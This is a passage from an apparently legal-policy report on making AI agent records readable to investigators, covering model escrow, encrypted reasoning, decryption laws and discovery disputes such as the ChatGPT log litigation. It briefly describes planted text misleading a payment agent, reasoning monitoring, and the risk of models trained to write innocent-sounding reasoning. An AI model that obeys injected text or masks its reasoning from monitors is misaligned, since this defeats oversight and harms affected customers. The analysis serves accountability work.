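
### What a working model deposit would contain

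An escrow agent who received only the weights could not run the model. A deposit that allowed replay and also made the logs readable would need at least six things:

| Material | Purpose | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running the model | Every new version, including minor updates |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces | Turning logged text into the numbers the model takes as input | Usually only a new family of models |
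| Inference code, the software that runs the model | Replay | Speed improvements, bug fixes and new hardware |
| Settings, including standing instructions and tool descriptions | Recreating the conditions of the incident | Potentially any working day |
| Log schema, the format documentation for the logs | Interpreting fields and codes | Any change in what the software logs |
| Reading tools | Searching and displaying the logs | Changes to the schema or to the computers that run the tools |

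If a developer changes its inference code every week but makes a deposit only every 13 weeks, the deposit matches the software in use for one week in 13. The developer could solve this by automatically depositing any changes with each release. That is easy for a schema, but for weights it means regularly sending the company's most valuable files to an outsider.

Storing the weights is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder because the weights have to be in the memory of specialised chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, holding the weights takes 11 chips (2,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 10.4), and the calculations need more memory. An escrow agent who needed this equipment for only a few days a year would probably rent it, but that could mean copying the weights to yet another company's data centre.

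The agent could verify the deposit by running a sample input and comparing the model's scores for the next word with scores the developer had recorded. The agent would have to allow for small differences, since different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The exact text the model processed during an incident would still have to come from the logs, because even a perfect deposit would not contain it.

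### Depositing only the schema and the reading tools

Depositing the log schema and reading tools would avoid most of these difficulties. The deposit would be small enough to update with every release and would need no special hardware. The SEC's concern about cybersecurity is also much weaker here, because a stolen schema would reveal how the developer labels its logs but would not give the thief the product, as stolen weights would.

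In the bank example, the schema would show that the software creates a table linking identifiers to records, and where that table is stored. It would not show which record in-3 refers to, but the regulator would know to ask for the table.

The developer can't revise a dated deposit after an incident, which is another advantage over a duty to supply documentation on request. A deposit would not prevent honest mistakes like the wrong specification in the USAir 5050 investigation, so someone would still have to test the schema against a real log.

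Leaving the weights out of escrow would mainly mean losing the ability to rerun the model. Anthropic changed its view of the Mythos 5 incident partly because it could test copies of the model, which it could not have done with a schema alone. But a regulator can get such tests through supervised access while the developer is in business and has kept the right version, so escrow of the weights helps only if the developer has closed, has deleted that version or is defying an order.

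A less burdensome remedy for deletion would be to require developers to keep each version of a model for a fixed period and to deposit a digital fingerprint of it, a short number computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. If the logs recorded the same fingerprint, a regulator could check that the model offered for testing was the one involved in the incident. Depositing the weights themselves would then matter only in cases of bankruptcy or outright defiance, which seem too narrow a basis for requiring it of every developer.

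Escrow of the schema and tools therefore probably keeps most of the benefit for finding out what an agent did, but much less for finding out why the model chose to do it. The trading firms' habit of starting with the logs is some evidence that the cheaper deposit would often be enough, but engineers could also read the firms' algorithms afterwards, so the firms did not have to rely on the logs alone.

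A schema can also identify a field as encrypted reasoning text without making the text readable. The SEC faced a similar problem in 2022, when commenters explained that cloud companies could not promise to produce brokers' records because often only the broker could decrypt them. The SEC agreed to accept a lighter promise, that the cloud company would help within its ability and not obstruct access. But it accepts this promise only for brokers that can access their records without the cloud company's help, including help with decryption. A deployer with encrypted reasoning text would fail the same test because the developer has the key.

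## Encrypted records and orders to decrypt them

Companies that deploy AI agents usually reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the developer's computers and receive a reply. The model generally keeps no memory between requests, so the deployer's software has to resend the conversation so far with each request. The model also works better if it gets its earlier reasoning back. Developers that want to hide this reasoning from customers therefore encrypt it and have customers store and return it unread.

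### How deployers come to hold text they can't read

Suppose the bank's agent receives a request to pay an electricity bill:

1. The agent's software sends the request to the developer, with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model writes some reasoning and asks to look up the bill.
3. The developer's server encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the tool call.
4. The agent's software runs the tool and sends back the result, together with the encrypted reasoning.
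5. The server decrypts the reasoning so that the model can continue.

The cycle repeats with later tool calls. By the time the agent makes the payment, the bank has a readable list of tool calls with long strings of meaningless characters between them.

On its newer models, Anthropic leaves the readable reasoning field empty by default. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the original text. On the most capable Claude models, customers can't turn reasoning off. A summary may omit details an investigator needs. For example, it might include only that the agent "confirmed the payee's details" when the full text shows that the agent found two account numbers and guessed which was right.

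OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also withholds the original text and provides a summary only if the customer asks. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the encrypted copies are for customers whose data OpenAI does not store. For other customers, OpenAI can store the earlier responses, and the customer's software refers to them by an identifier. Such a customer may hold no copy of the reasoning, even an encrypted one.

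Customers pay for the hidden reasoning, so they can see how much of it there was. In a sample response from OpenAI's documentation, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens (words or pieces of words) the model produced.

OpenAI also encrypts its summaries of long conversations. When a conversation grows too long, the server can condense it into a single item that keeps the important information. OpenAI describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". In the example in OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the user's message stays readable and one encrypted item replaces the rest. xAI, which develops the Grok models, also has customers store encrypted summaries.

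Encrypted summaries could damage a log more than encrypted reasoning does, because they can replace text that was readable before. OpenAI lets customers drop the older items from later requests. A careful deployer will save those items elsewhere, but one that keeps only what its agent needs to continue will lose the readable tool calls and results too, and decrypting the summary would not fully recover them.

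The developer may have its own copy of the conversation, but perhaps not for long. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, then deletes them automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content from them. Once the developer's copy is deleted, the deployer may hold the only copy of the encrypted text, to which only the developer has the key.

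### The developers' reasons for encryption

Anthropic's main reason for encryption is to stop rivals from copying its models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Reasoning text is especially useful for this. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, an article for customers, distillers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts.

Preventing distillation is a good reason to hide reasoning from customers in general, since a developer can't easily tell which of them are rivals. It is a much weaker reason to hide reasoning from a regulator, who might need a few pages about one payment, because distillation takes large volumes of text. There have also been exceptions for selected customers. In January 2026, Amazon's cloud business, which resells access to Claude, told customers who wanted the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to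 contact their account team (AWS, *Extended thinking*, 2026). That offer may not extend to current models, but it suggests that developers can disclose some reasoning and still protect against copying.

Privacy is another reason. Anthropic points out that encrypted reasoning can contain private information that a person inspecting the transcript can't see. On its newest models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it in a conversation, which limits the harm from a leaked log. Much of the private information probably comes from the conversation, which the regulator already has in readable form. But the model may also have drawn conclusions about the customer, such as that they are ill or in debt, so decrypted text needs at least as much protection as the rest of the log.

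Privacy measures can also destroy evidence. A technical page with the same title, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, advises customers who remove secrets, personal data or injected text from a conversation to also remove all the encrypted reasoning after the point where that material first appears. Injected text is text planted to mislead the model, such as a false account number in an invoice. If injected text led the bank's agent to pay the wrong person, following this advice would remove the reasoning an investigator most wants. The bank could avoid this by keeping an untouched copy of the record in a separate archive.

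There are several safety arguments for encryption. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, returned its reasoning in plain text except for passages that safety systems had flagged. Anthropic now also argues that models trained by distillation can acquire dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. When OpenAI first hid its models' reasoning in 2024, it wanted to leave the text unmoderated so that it could watch for signs of misbehaviour, but did not want to show it to users in that form.

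OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. This seems to favour giving regulators access, since an investigator would read the reasoning for much the same purpose. But if regulators punished developers for what the reasoning contained, developers might train their models to write more innocent-sounding reasoning. Regulators could reduce this danger by penalising developers for what the agent did and using the reasoning only to help explain it.

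OpenAI does not always treat readable reasoning as too dangerous. Its gpt-oss model gives full access to the reasoning, as a user notes in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI has published the model's weights, so anyone who runs it can read everything it writes. The company may reasonably be more cautious with stronger models.

These reasons all support limiting who sees the decrypted text and how much they see. None seems to justify refusing to show a regulator a few relevant passages in confidence.

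### Laws that compel decryption

Governments have argued with phone companies, software firms and device makers about encryption for decades. The resulting laws differ mainly in whether they require a company only to use its existing ability to decrypt data or to create a new one.

The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that the government can intercept calls with a court order or other lawful authorisation. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier has to decrypt a customer's communication only if it provided the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt the communication". A carrier that sells encrypted calls and keeps the keys must therefore decrypt them, but a carrier has no such duty if the customer used someone else's encryption app or if it designed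 its own service so that only customers have the keys.

CALEA also does not authorize officials to require a particular design or prohibit a feature, so a carrier can avoid the duty to decrypt by switching to a design in which it has no keys.

Part III of the UK's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* applies to anyone with a key, not only carriers. If the police, an intelligence agency or another authorised body has lawfully obtained encrypted information, it can serve a notice requiring that person to disclose it in intelligible form. Section 49 requires the notice to be proportionate and allows it only if there is no other reasonably practicable way to get the readable text.

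Under RIPA, information counts as intelligible once it is back in the condition it was in before encryption. The recipient of a notice therefore does not have to explain the original, even if it was obscure or full of codes.

Australia passed its Assistance and Access Act in 2018. A "technical assistance notice" can require a provider to give help it can already give, including removing encryption that the provider itself applied. A "technical capability notice" can require a provider to build something new, but not a new ability to remove encryption. Neither notice can require a provider to introduce a systemic weakness, which the act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. Technology companies complained that the definition was too vague, partly because the act allows weaknesses introduced selectively for a particular target.

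US courts can also order help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets them issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), FBI agents investigating an illegal gambling business wanted to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. The phone company refused to provide the lines that would let them do this discreetly. The Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold an order requiring the company to help. The majority stressed that the company was closely connected to the matter, that the FBI had no other practical way to carry out the surveillance, and that the burden was small. The company regularly used the same kind of device itself, and the order provided for payment.

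In 2016 the FBI relied on the All Writs Act to seek Apple's help in unlocking an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple did not have the passcode, so a magistrate judge ordered the company to write software that would disable the phone's protections against repeated guessing. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and objected that the software would endanger other iPhones if it leaked. It also argued that an order to write code was compelled speech. The government withdrew its request after an outside party helped the FBI unlock the phone, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful.

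A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile rejected a similar request in a drugs case. The phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could already extract some data without the passcode. The judge still refused the order, mainly because Congress had considered the subject and had not given the government this power. A regulator that wants to compel AI developers to decrypt records would have a stronger legal basis in a statute that expressly grants that power than in a general power to demand assistance.

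### Applying these laws to encrypted reasoning

These laws concern communications, crime and national security, so they apply to AI regulation mostly by analogy. CALEA covers telecommunications carriers and excludes information services, and an AI model's API is much more like an information service. The Australian act covers most electronic services with users in Australia, but its compulsory notices are for investigating serious crime and for national security. RIPA comes closest, because a notice can also be justified by a public authority's need to exercise a statutory power effectively. Even then, the authority needs permission, often from a judge.

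The privacy interests differ too. A phone company that resists decryption is often protecting what its customers said to each other. With encrypted reasoning, the developer's own model wrote the text, and the developer is hiding it from its customer. That customer, such as a bank, might want someone to read it.

The distinction between using a key and building a new way in still helps to sort the orders that a regulator might give:

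| Order to the developer | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Decrypt the reasoning that led to the payment | Using a key the developer already has |
| Hand over the key | Surrendering something it already has, which may also open other customers' records |
| Keep old keys while customers must keep their logs | A new retention duty, but no new way into the records |
| Decrypt a log stored under a key that only the customer has | Defeating encryption the developer can't undo |
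| Supply a permanent tool for reading any customer's reasoning | Building a new way in, which a thief or dishonest official could also use |

Decrypting specific passages falls well within the limits of all three statutes. The developer supplied the encryption, which is a condition under CALEA, and has the key, which is a condition under both CALEA and RIPA. Under the Australian act, it would be removing protection that it applied itself. The burden looks small by the standard of *New York Telephone*, since the developer's server routinely decrypts reasoning as part of its service.

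A developer could object that its server decrypts the text only for the model, and that displaying it to a person would be a new capability. But once the server has the plaintext, saving a copy takes little engineering, unlike Apple's having to write software to weaken a phone. Customers could also get full Claude 4 reasoning through an account team, which suggests that a way to show it to people has existed.

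In other cases, the customer controls the key. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an option, then under development, to store customers' content on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that its staff don't have. Anthropic lets customers keep their logs in their own storage and manage the encryption keys themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports. The regulator should then direct its order to the bank, which has the key. If the bank's log contains reasoning that the developer encrypted separately, investigators will need the bank to decrypt the log and the developer to decrypt the reasoning.

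### Demanding the text or the key

A regulator normally wants the decrypted text, and giving it the key as well could expose far more than the investigation needs. In 2013 the FBI sought data about one user of Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users. A court ordered the company to surrender keys that protected everyone's traffic. The owner, Ladar Levison, had offered to collect that user's data himself, but prosecutors refused. He eventually handed over the keys and shut down the service.

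RIPA normally lets the recipient of a notice supply the readable text and keep the key. Investigators can insist on the key only with a special direction, which can be given only if accepting the text alone would defeat the purpose of the notice. The person giving the direction must consider what other information the key would decrypt and any harm to the recipient's business. Both points weigh heavily against demanding an AI developer's key if it protects the reasoning its system produced for many customers.

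Section 50 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA) also requires a recipient who does not possess the encrypted information to disclose the key itself. This could apply to an AI developer, which after 30 days may have a key but no copy of the reasoning. The regulator can avoid this by attaching the encrypted blocks from the deployer's log to its order, so that the developer can decrypt them and return the text.

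Sending the blocks also stops the developer from choosing which records to decrypt, but it does not prove that the developer has returned the complete text. The regulator can compare the length of the text with the number of reasoning tokens in the log. If the log shows 1,024 tokens and the developer supplies 300, some of the text is missing. This check would not catch a developer that rewrote a sentence, so in serious cases an inspector could watch the decryption on the developer's premises. The regulator would then have good reason to believe that the text is what the model wrote, even without holding the key, though the text may not explain why the model acted.

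### Lost and expired keys

Companies commonly replace their encryption keys periodically so that a stolen key opens fewer records. If a developer destroys an old key, neither the developer nor the regulator can decrypt the records encrypted with it. Suppose the bank's agent makes the wrong payment on March 1. The developer deletes its copy of the conversation on March 31 and destroys the key in June. If the regulator asks for the agent's reasoning in September, the bank can produce the complete encrypted log, but nobody can decrypt it.

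An order to decrypt does not help once a company no longer has the key. Under section 53 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, if someone accused of disobeying a notice produces enough evidence to raise the issue of whether they had the key, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they did. A person who once had the key must still hand over any information that would help to recover it or the text, but there may be none. The Act allows punishment for withholding a key but does not require a company to keep every key it has used.

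Anthropic ties encrypted reasoning on some models to the account that produced it, and its API may also ignore reasoning from an account that is no longer in good standing. These restrictions can look like expired keys, but they determine whether a model can use the reasoning in a conversation and do not show that Anthropic has lost the ability to decrypt it. If a regulator used its own account to replay the bank's conversation, the API could omit the earlier reasoning and still return an answer. The regulator would then be testing the model with different information from what it had when it made the payment.

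The law could prevent the loss by requiring developers to keep each key for as long as any customer has to keep logs that depend on it. This would increase the harm from a stolen key, but the thief would also need the encrypted text, much of which would be scattered across customers' systems. Alternatively, a regulator that learns of an incident could immediately order the developer to decrypt and preserve the relevant reasoning. Developers could then store keys for less time, but the order would fail if the incident were discovered after the key was gone. For agents that make payments or other decisions that people may not question for months, requiring developers to keep the keys is probably safer.

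## Making evidence readable in litigation

Laws on decryption do not help when a record is unreadable because it uses an undocumented code or because only one company's software can open it. US civil courts have a broader rule, which they apply during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial when each side gathers evidence. Each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, and question witnesses under oath in depositions. If they can't agree on what one side must hand over, a judge decides. A regulator that sues a company in federal court can generally use discovery too.

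### The duty to translate data

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side inspect, copy, test or sample the other's documents and data. The text, reproduced in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*, covers both data that is readable as it stands and data that becomes readable only "after translation by the responding party into a reasonably usable form". This duty to translate is not limited to one industry or type of file.

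The rule has explicitly covered computer data since 1970. Under the drafting committee's official note from that year, if the requesting side could in practice use the data only with the other side's equipment, a judge could require the respondent to "use his devices to translate the data" into usable form, which often meant printing it. The judge could also narrow the request or make the requesting side pay.

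In *Adams v. Dan River Mills, Inc.*, a case about alleged racial discrimination at a textile company, Judge Dalton (1972) quoted this note. The plaintiffs wanted the payroll file on computer cards or tapes to calculate statistics. The company objected that the plaintiffs already had printouts with the same information. Dalton thought the note directly covered only the preparation of something like a printout, but saw no reason for it to rule out cards or tapes. Since these would make the analysis cheaper and more accurate, Dalton ordered the company to produce them and the plaintiffs to pay for preparing them.

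Whether records are usable therefore depends on what the reader wants to do with them. If an AI developer printed a million transcripts, a regulator could read any one of them but would struggle to search them all. Cen and colleagues describe a similar dispute in litigation over MiDAS, a Michigan computer system that accused people of unemployment fraud. (The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of its findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud.) The state agency proposed to supply claimants' records by opening each screen, printing it and scanning the printout. The defendants' lawyers argued that a single database query could export the same data. The judge wanted to hear from both sides' IT staff before settling the technical question, but did not let the agency treat the most laborious method as the starting point.

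The drafting committee wrote in a 2006 note that a company should not convert searchable data into a form that is harder to search, and that it may have to provide some technical support or information about its software. An AI developer's table of event codes seems to be information of this kind.

In *United States v. Davey* (Werker, 1975), a tax audit case, the IRS demanded 37 reels of tape containing an insurance group's records of expenses and losses, and the company offered printouts instead. Werker applied Rule 34 and *Adams* by analogy and ordered the company to supply the data on tape, because the IRS would otherwise have to check many thousands of pages by hand. But Werker let the company keep the originals and supply copies at the IRS's expense. The company's subsidiary would not let outsiders use its computer, and the IRS did not want the subsidiary to run the IRS's programs. Werker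 did not give the IRS a right to use that computer and left it to find a compatible one elsewhere.

The appeals court removed both conditions. In *United States v. Davey* (Mansfield 1976), it held that the IRS was entitled to the original tapes and that the company could pay about $1,305 for copies if it wanted them. The decision rested on the IRS's power to summon records, not on Rule 34, so it is only indirect authority for ordinary discovery. But its reasoning applies to any investigator. An auditor should not have to rely on a taxpayer's sworn statement that a printout matches the tape, or prove tampering with a copy before seeing the original. The court did not discuss who should supply the computer, but under the IRS's 1998 rules the taxpayer would now have to.

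### Limits on the duty

Rule 34 covers only what a party has in its "possession, custody, or control", which can exclude the means of reading its records. In a case that Cen and colleagues describe, Houston teachers sued their school district over a secret formula used to score their performance. When the teachers requested the source code, the district said that the software company SAS had it. The teachers' expert eventually saw some of the code but couldn't reproduce the scores, because each one depended on other teachers' data.

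A bank customer who sued only the bank would get the encrypted reasoning text in discovery, but not the key. The customer could subpoena the developer for the key, but courts give companies outside a lawsuit more protection against such demands than the parties.

The request must also be proportionate to the needs of the case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about Meta's Llama models, the court ordered Meta to produce the data it had used for later training on intellectual property safety, but refused access to the much larger body of raw data from which Meta had selected it.

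There is also no general duty to create evidence. Mansfield accepted that a tax summons cannot require a company to prepare records that do not yet exist, and Rule 34 has much the same limit because a party cannot possess a record that was never made. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged a program that had reduced their care budgets. The state handed over the program's training data and formula, but it had no accuracy tests to produce because it had never run any. The court ordered regular testing only as a remedy, after finding that the program violated the Constitution.

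Under these rules, decrypting an AI agent's stored reasoning is translation, while a new report on what the model's activations meant would be new evidence. Replaying the model falls somewhere in between, because the activations do not exist until someone runs it. But Rule 34 lets the requesting side "test" things as well as copy them, so a judge could plausibly let that side's expert run the saved model on the developer's equipment. The developer would still not have to invent a way to interpret the results.

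### Access to the source code of DNA software

Companies often argue that a description of how their system works is enough. Courts have considered this argument many times in disputes over TrueAllele, a program that analyses samples containing several people's DNA. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the defendant contributed to the sample than if they did not. Defendants have asked for the source code so they can check it for errors.

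In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused to order disclosure. It reasoned that the defence's expert had shown an understanding of the method, which patents and published articles also described. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits what the recipient can do with the material. The court noted that 35 of the 36 validation studies came from law enforcement agencies or TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics. The version used in *Pickett* was also newer than every validation study the state had cited.

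The *Pickett* court's best evidence that code could hide an error came from FST, another program based on the same general method. A federal court had ordered disclosure of FST's code in 2016, and an audit found that the program left out some DNA locations that carried little information. This omission was not apparent from the published method or the documentation. According to Cen and colleagues, it later turned out to make the program overstate the likelihood of guilt.

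A correct description of a program can leave out a step that changes the result. In a simplified example, a program calculates a ratio for each of three locations and multiplies them together. The ratios are 20, 10 and 0.5, so the result is 100. The third location slightly favours the defendant. If the code drops it for being too close to 1, the result is 200, which makes the evidence look twice as strong. The description "the program multiplies the ratios from different locations" fits both versions. A validation study could also miss the difference if it checked only that contributors usually got high ratios and other people low ones.

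The software around an AI model can hide the same kind of choice. A manual might state that a payment agent checks every account number against the payee's saved details, while the code skips the check for new payees. A programmer could find this by reading the code, but if the model itself had learned to handle new payees less carefully, an investigator would have to test the model.

*Pickett* is an exception. Cen and colleagues examined all 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties contested access to the source code and found that courts refused to compel disclosure in 21. The *Pickett* court criticised earlier rulings for relying uncritically on the same evidence from the developer, so the 21 refusals were not independent judgments about the software. Defendants also need evidence of a hidden flaw to get the code, but they usually need the code to find the flaw. The defence in *Pickett*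 could cite FST, a different program, only because another court had already compelled disclosure of its code.

Even an offer of access may be of little use. Cybergenetics offered to let the defence inspect TrueAllele's code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and no electronic devices. The reviewer would have needed $3 million of insurance and faced an automatic liability of $1 million. The court found these terms too burdensome to allow any meaningful review. An expert with only a pen can't search the code or run it, so the conditions of an inspection can deprive the expert of the means to read the code.

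### The ChatGPT logs

The largest dispute of this kind over AI records began in December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Other publishers and authors also sued, and the plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs partly to find out how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the plaintiffs asked for 120 million in July 2025 but accepted OpenAI's proposal to provide 20 million with identifying information removed. In October, OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

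In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) argued that at least 99.99% of the 20 million sampled conversations were irrelevant. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. If only those conversations mattered, handing over the rest would be a large intrusion for little benefit.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had already ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on November 7, 2025. In *Order*, she found that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying information and the case's protective order would fail to protect users. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire 5-million-record sample. In December, she refused to reconsider.

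District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. He agreed that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying information and the protective order were enough to protect privacy, and noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily. OpenAI had cited no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method. Stein also accepted that conversations without any copied text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. This also seems right statistically, because nobody can work out how common copying is from a file that contains only the suspected copies.

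ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes Wang's March 2026 order for two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million. This brought the total she had ordered to 108 million. The additional logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al* records that in January Wang had rejected most of the plaintiffs' other attempts to expand discovery.

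The logs were conversations in ordinary language, so the plaintiffs could understand them without a key or a table of codes, but they needed a way to search them. Wang's November order did not require OpenAI to supply format documentation or search software. OpenAI provided access under controls that limit copying and printing, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise chats.

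OpenAI's offer to run the searches was a form of translation, but it would have left the plaintiffs dependent on their opponent's tools. According to the lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review, a party that doesn't control the search software may be unable to check that the results are complete or try a different theory. This concern is close to the appeals court's reasoning in *Davey*, though the judges in the OpenAI case did not give it as their reason. A similar problem arose in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where a specialist recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

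OpenAI set up an inspection environment, known as the sandbox, for the training data. The News Plaintiffs (2026) describe it as a single room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, they lost search results from one of the machines after spending more than 150 hours on the work, and they blamed OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI says that the Times had requested a change to the machine and was wrongly storing its results on a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to run the searches again. Whoever was at fault, an investigator who works on a developer's equipment should keep a separate copy of the search programs and results, if the terms of access allow it.

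The court appears to have settled on having OpenAI search its training data for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. This shifted the work to the company that knew the system best, but the publishers again had to trust OpenAI to run the searches properly. Such searches can also miss paraphrases and very short excerpts.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly hiding what it could search. They say OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient tools for searching the training data, and in May 2025 that it would have to design a system to search the logs. They allege that it had already searched both. They also accuse OpenAI of redacting the 20 million logs so heavily that they became "unusable". AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson calling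 the allegations "blatantly false".

Outsiders can't yet judge who is right, because the testimony the motion relies on is largely redacted in the public documents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Wang found in March that OpenAI's witness was not properly prepared and that a pattern of objections had frustrated the questioning. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that the case was awaiting a ruling on whether the judge could decide it without a trial.

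If the allegations are true, the court spent two years ruling on burden based on false information about the developer's tools. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking at the start for a list of the search tools the developer's staff use and for an engineer to demonstrate them.

### A test for requests to see inside a model

Cen and colleagues attribute disputes like these to unequal access to the model, its data, its documentation, logs of its use, expertise, computing power and infrastructure, which includes the tools developers use to analyse their own systems. The publishers' fight with OpenAI was about both logs and infrastructure.

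They propose a three-step test to help judges decide what access to order. It is not law, but it draws on existing rules about relevance and proportionality:

1. The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the requesting side can already prove its claim, or if it couldn't prove the claim even with everything the developer has.
2. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the developer. The result must be at least as high as the same ratio for a baseline, which is the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim.
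3. The developer can offer an alternative that is just as useful for proving the claim and has no worse a ratio. It can even let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion from the missing evidence instead of giving access.

Suppose the bank's customer sues the developer, alleging that the model tends to guess an account number when it can't find the right one. The customer asks for a copy of the weights or, failing that, supervised access to the model's internals, to find out whether the model represented its own uncertainty. If the claim were only that the customer had not authorised the payment, the log would probably be enough and the request would fail at step 1. A claim about a tendency to guess needs more than one log. Even then, the request would fail if nobody, including the developer, could tell from the activations whether the model was guessing. Whether a court grants access could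 therefore depend on the progress of interpretability research.

If the methods were good enough, the judge would go on to step 2. The baseline here would be running the saved model on many similar payments and counting how often it guessed. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the requesting side would have to spend to obtain equivalent access, and risk by the size of a possible loss and its probability. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

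| Access | Benefit | Risk | Benefit ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the saved model (baseline) | $1,000 million | $20,000 | 50,000 |
| Supervised access to internals | $1,100 million | $40,000 | 27,500 |
| Copy of the weights | $1,000 million | $1 million | 1,000 |

The benefits are so large because the customer would have to train an equivalent model to get any of these kinds of access on its own. Supervised access is worth more because it includes the developer's interpretability tools. The risk estimate for handing over a copy is based on an assumed 0.1% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $1 billion.

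The request for a copy fails by a wide margin. Similarly, in Cen and colleagues' own example, a publisher's request for a model's weights would probably fail. But supervised access fails as well, even though it adds $100 million of benefit for only $20,000 of extra risk. When the baseline is very safe, a request that doubles a tiny risk must also double the benefit. Comparing the extra benefit with the extra risk would make more sense. Measuring benefit by the cost of replacing a model is also questionable, because that cost reveals little about how much access to the model would help this customer.

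The customer would still be entitled to the baseline tests. These might be better evidence than the model's activations for a claim about how often it guesses.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for certain harms from defective products, including software and AI systems, without proof of negligence. If an injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to the directive's preamble, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying the available evidence. The directive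 goes somewhat further than *Davey*, but it does not require new research into what a model's activations mean.

If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this. US judges can also treat facts as established against a party that disobeys a discovery order, but they can choose other penalties, and the other side may have to argue at length for one, as the publishers did against OpenAI. Even when the defendant discloses everything, the directive requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the technology's complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

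The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no such disclosure rules. Under the new directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. It might help someone whose agent deleted years of family photographs, but not the bank customer whose money went to the wrong account, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

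A presumption gives developers a strong reason to make evidence readable without forcing them to reveal their secrets. The court in the Houston teachers' case took a similar approach, holding that the proper remedy for decisions based on a secret formula was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. But a developer may decide that paying compensation is cheaper than opening its records. The injured person would then be compensated, but a regulator trying to prevent another incident would still not know what went wrong.

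## Duties to explain data and algorithms in platform and data law

Regulators that supervise online platforms can demand data and explanations without suing. The most detailed rules are in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates and supervises. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

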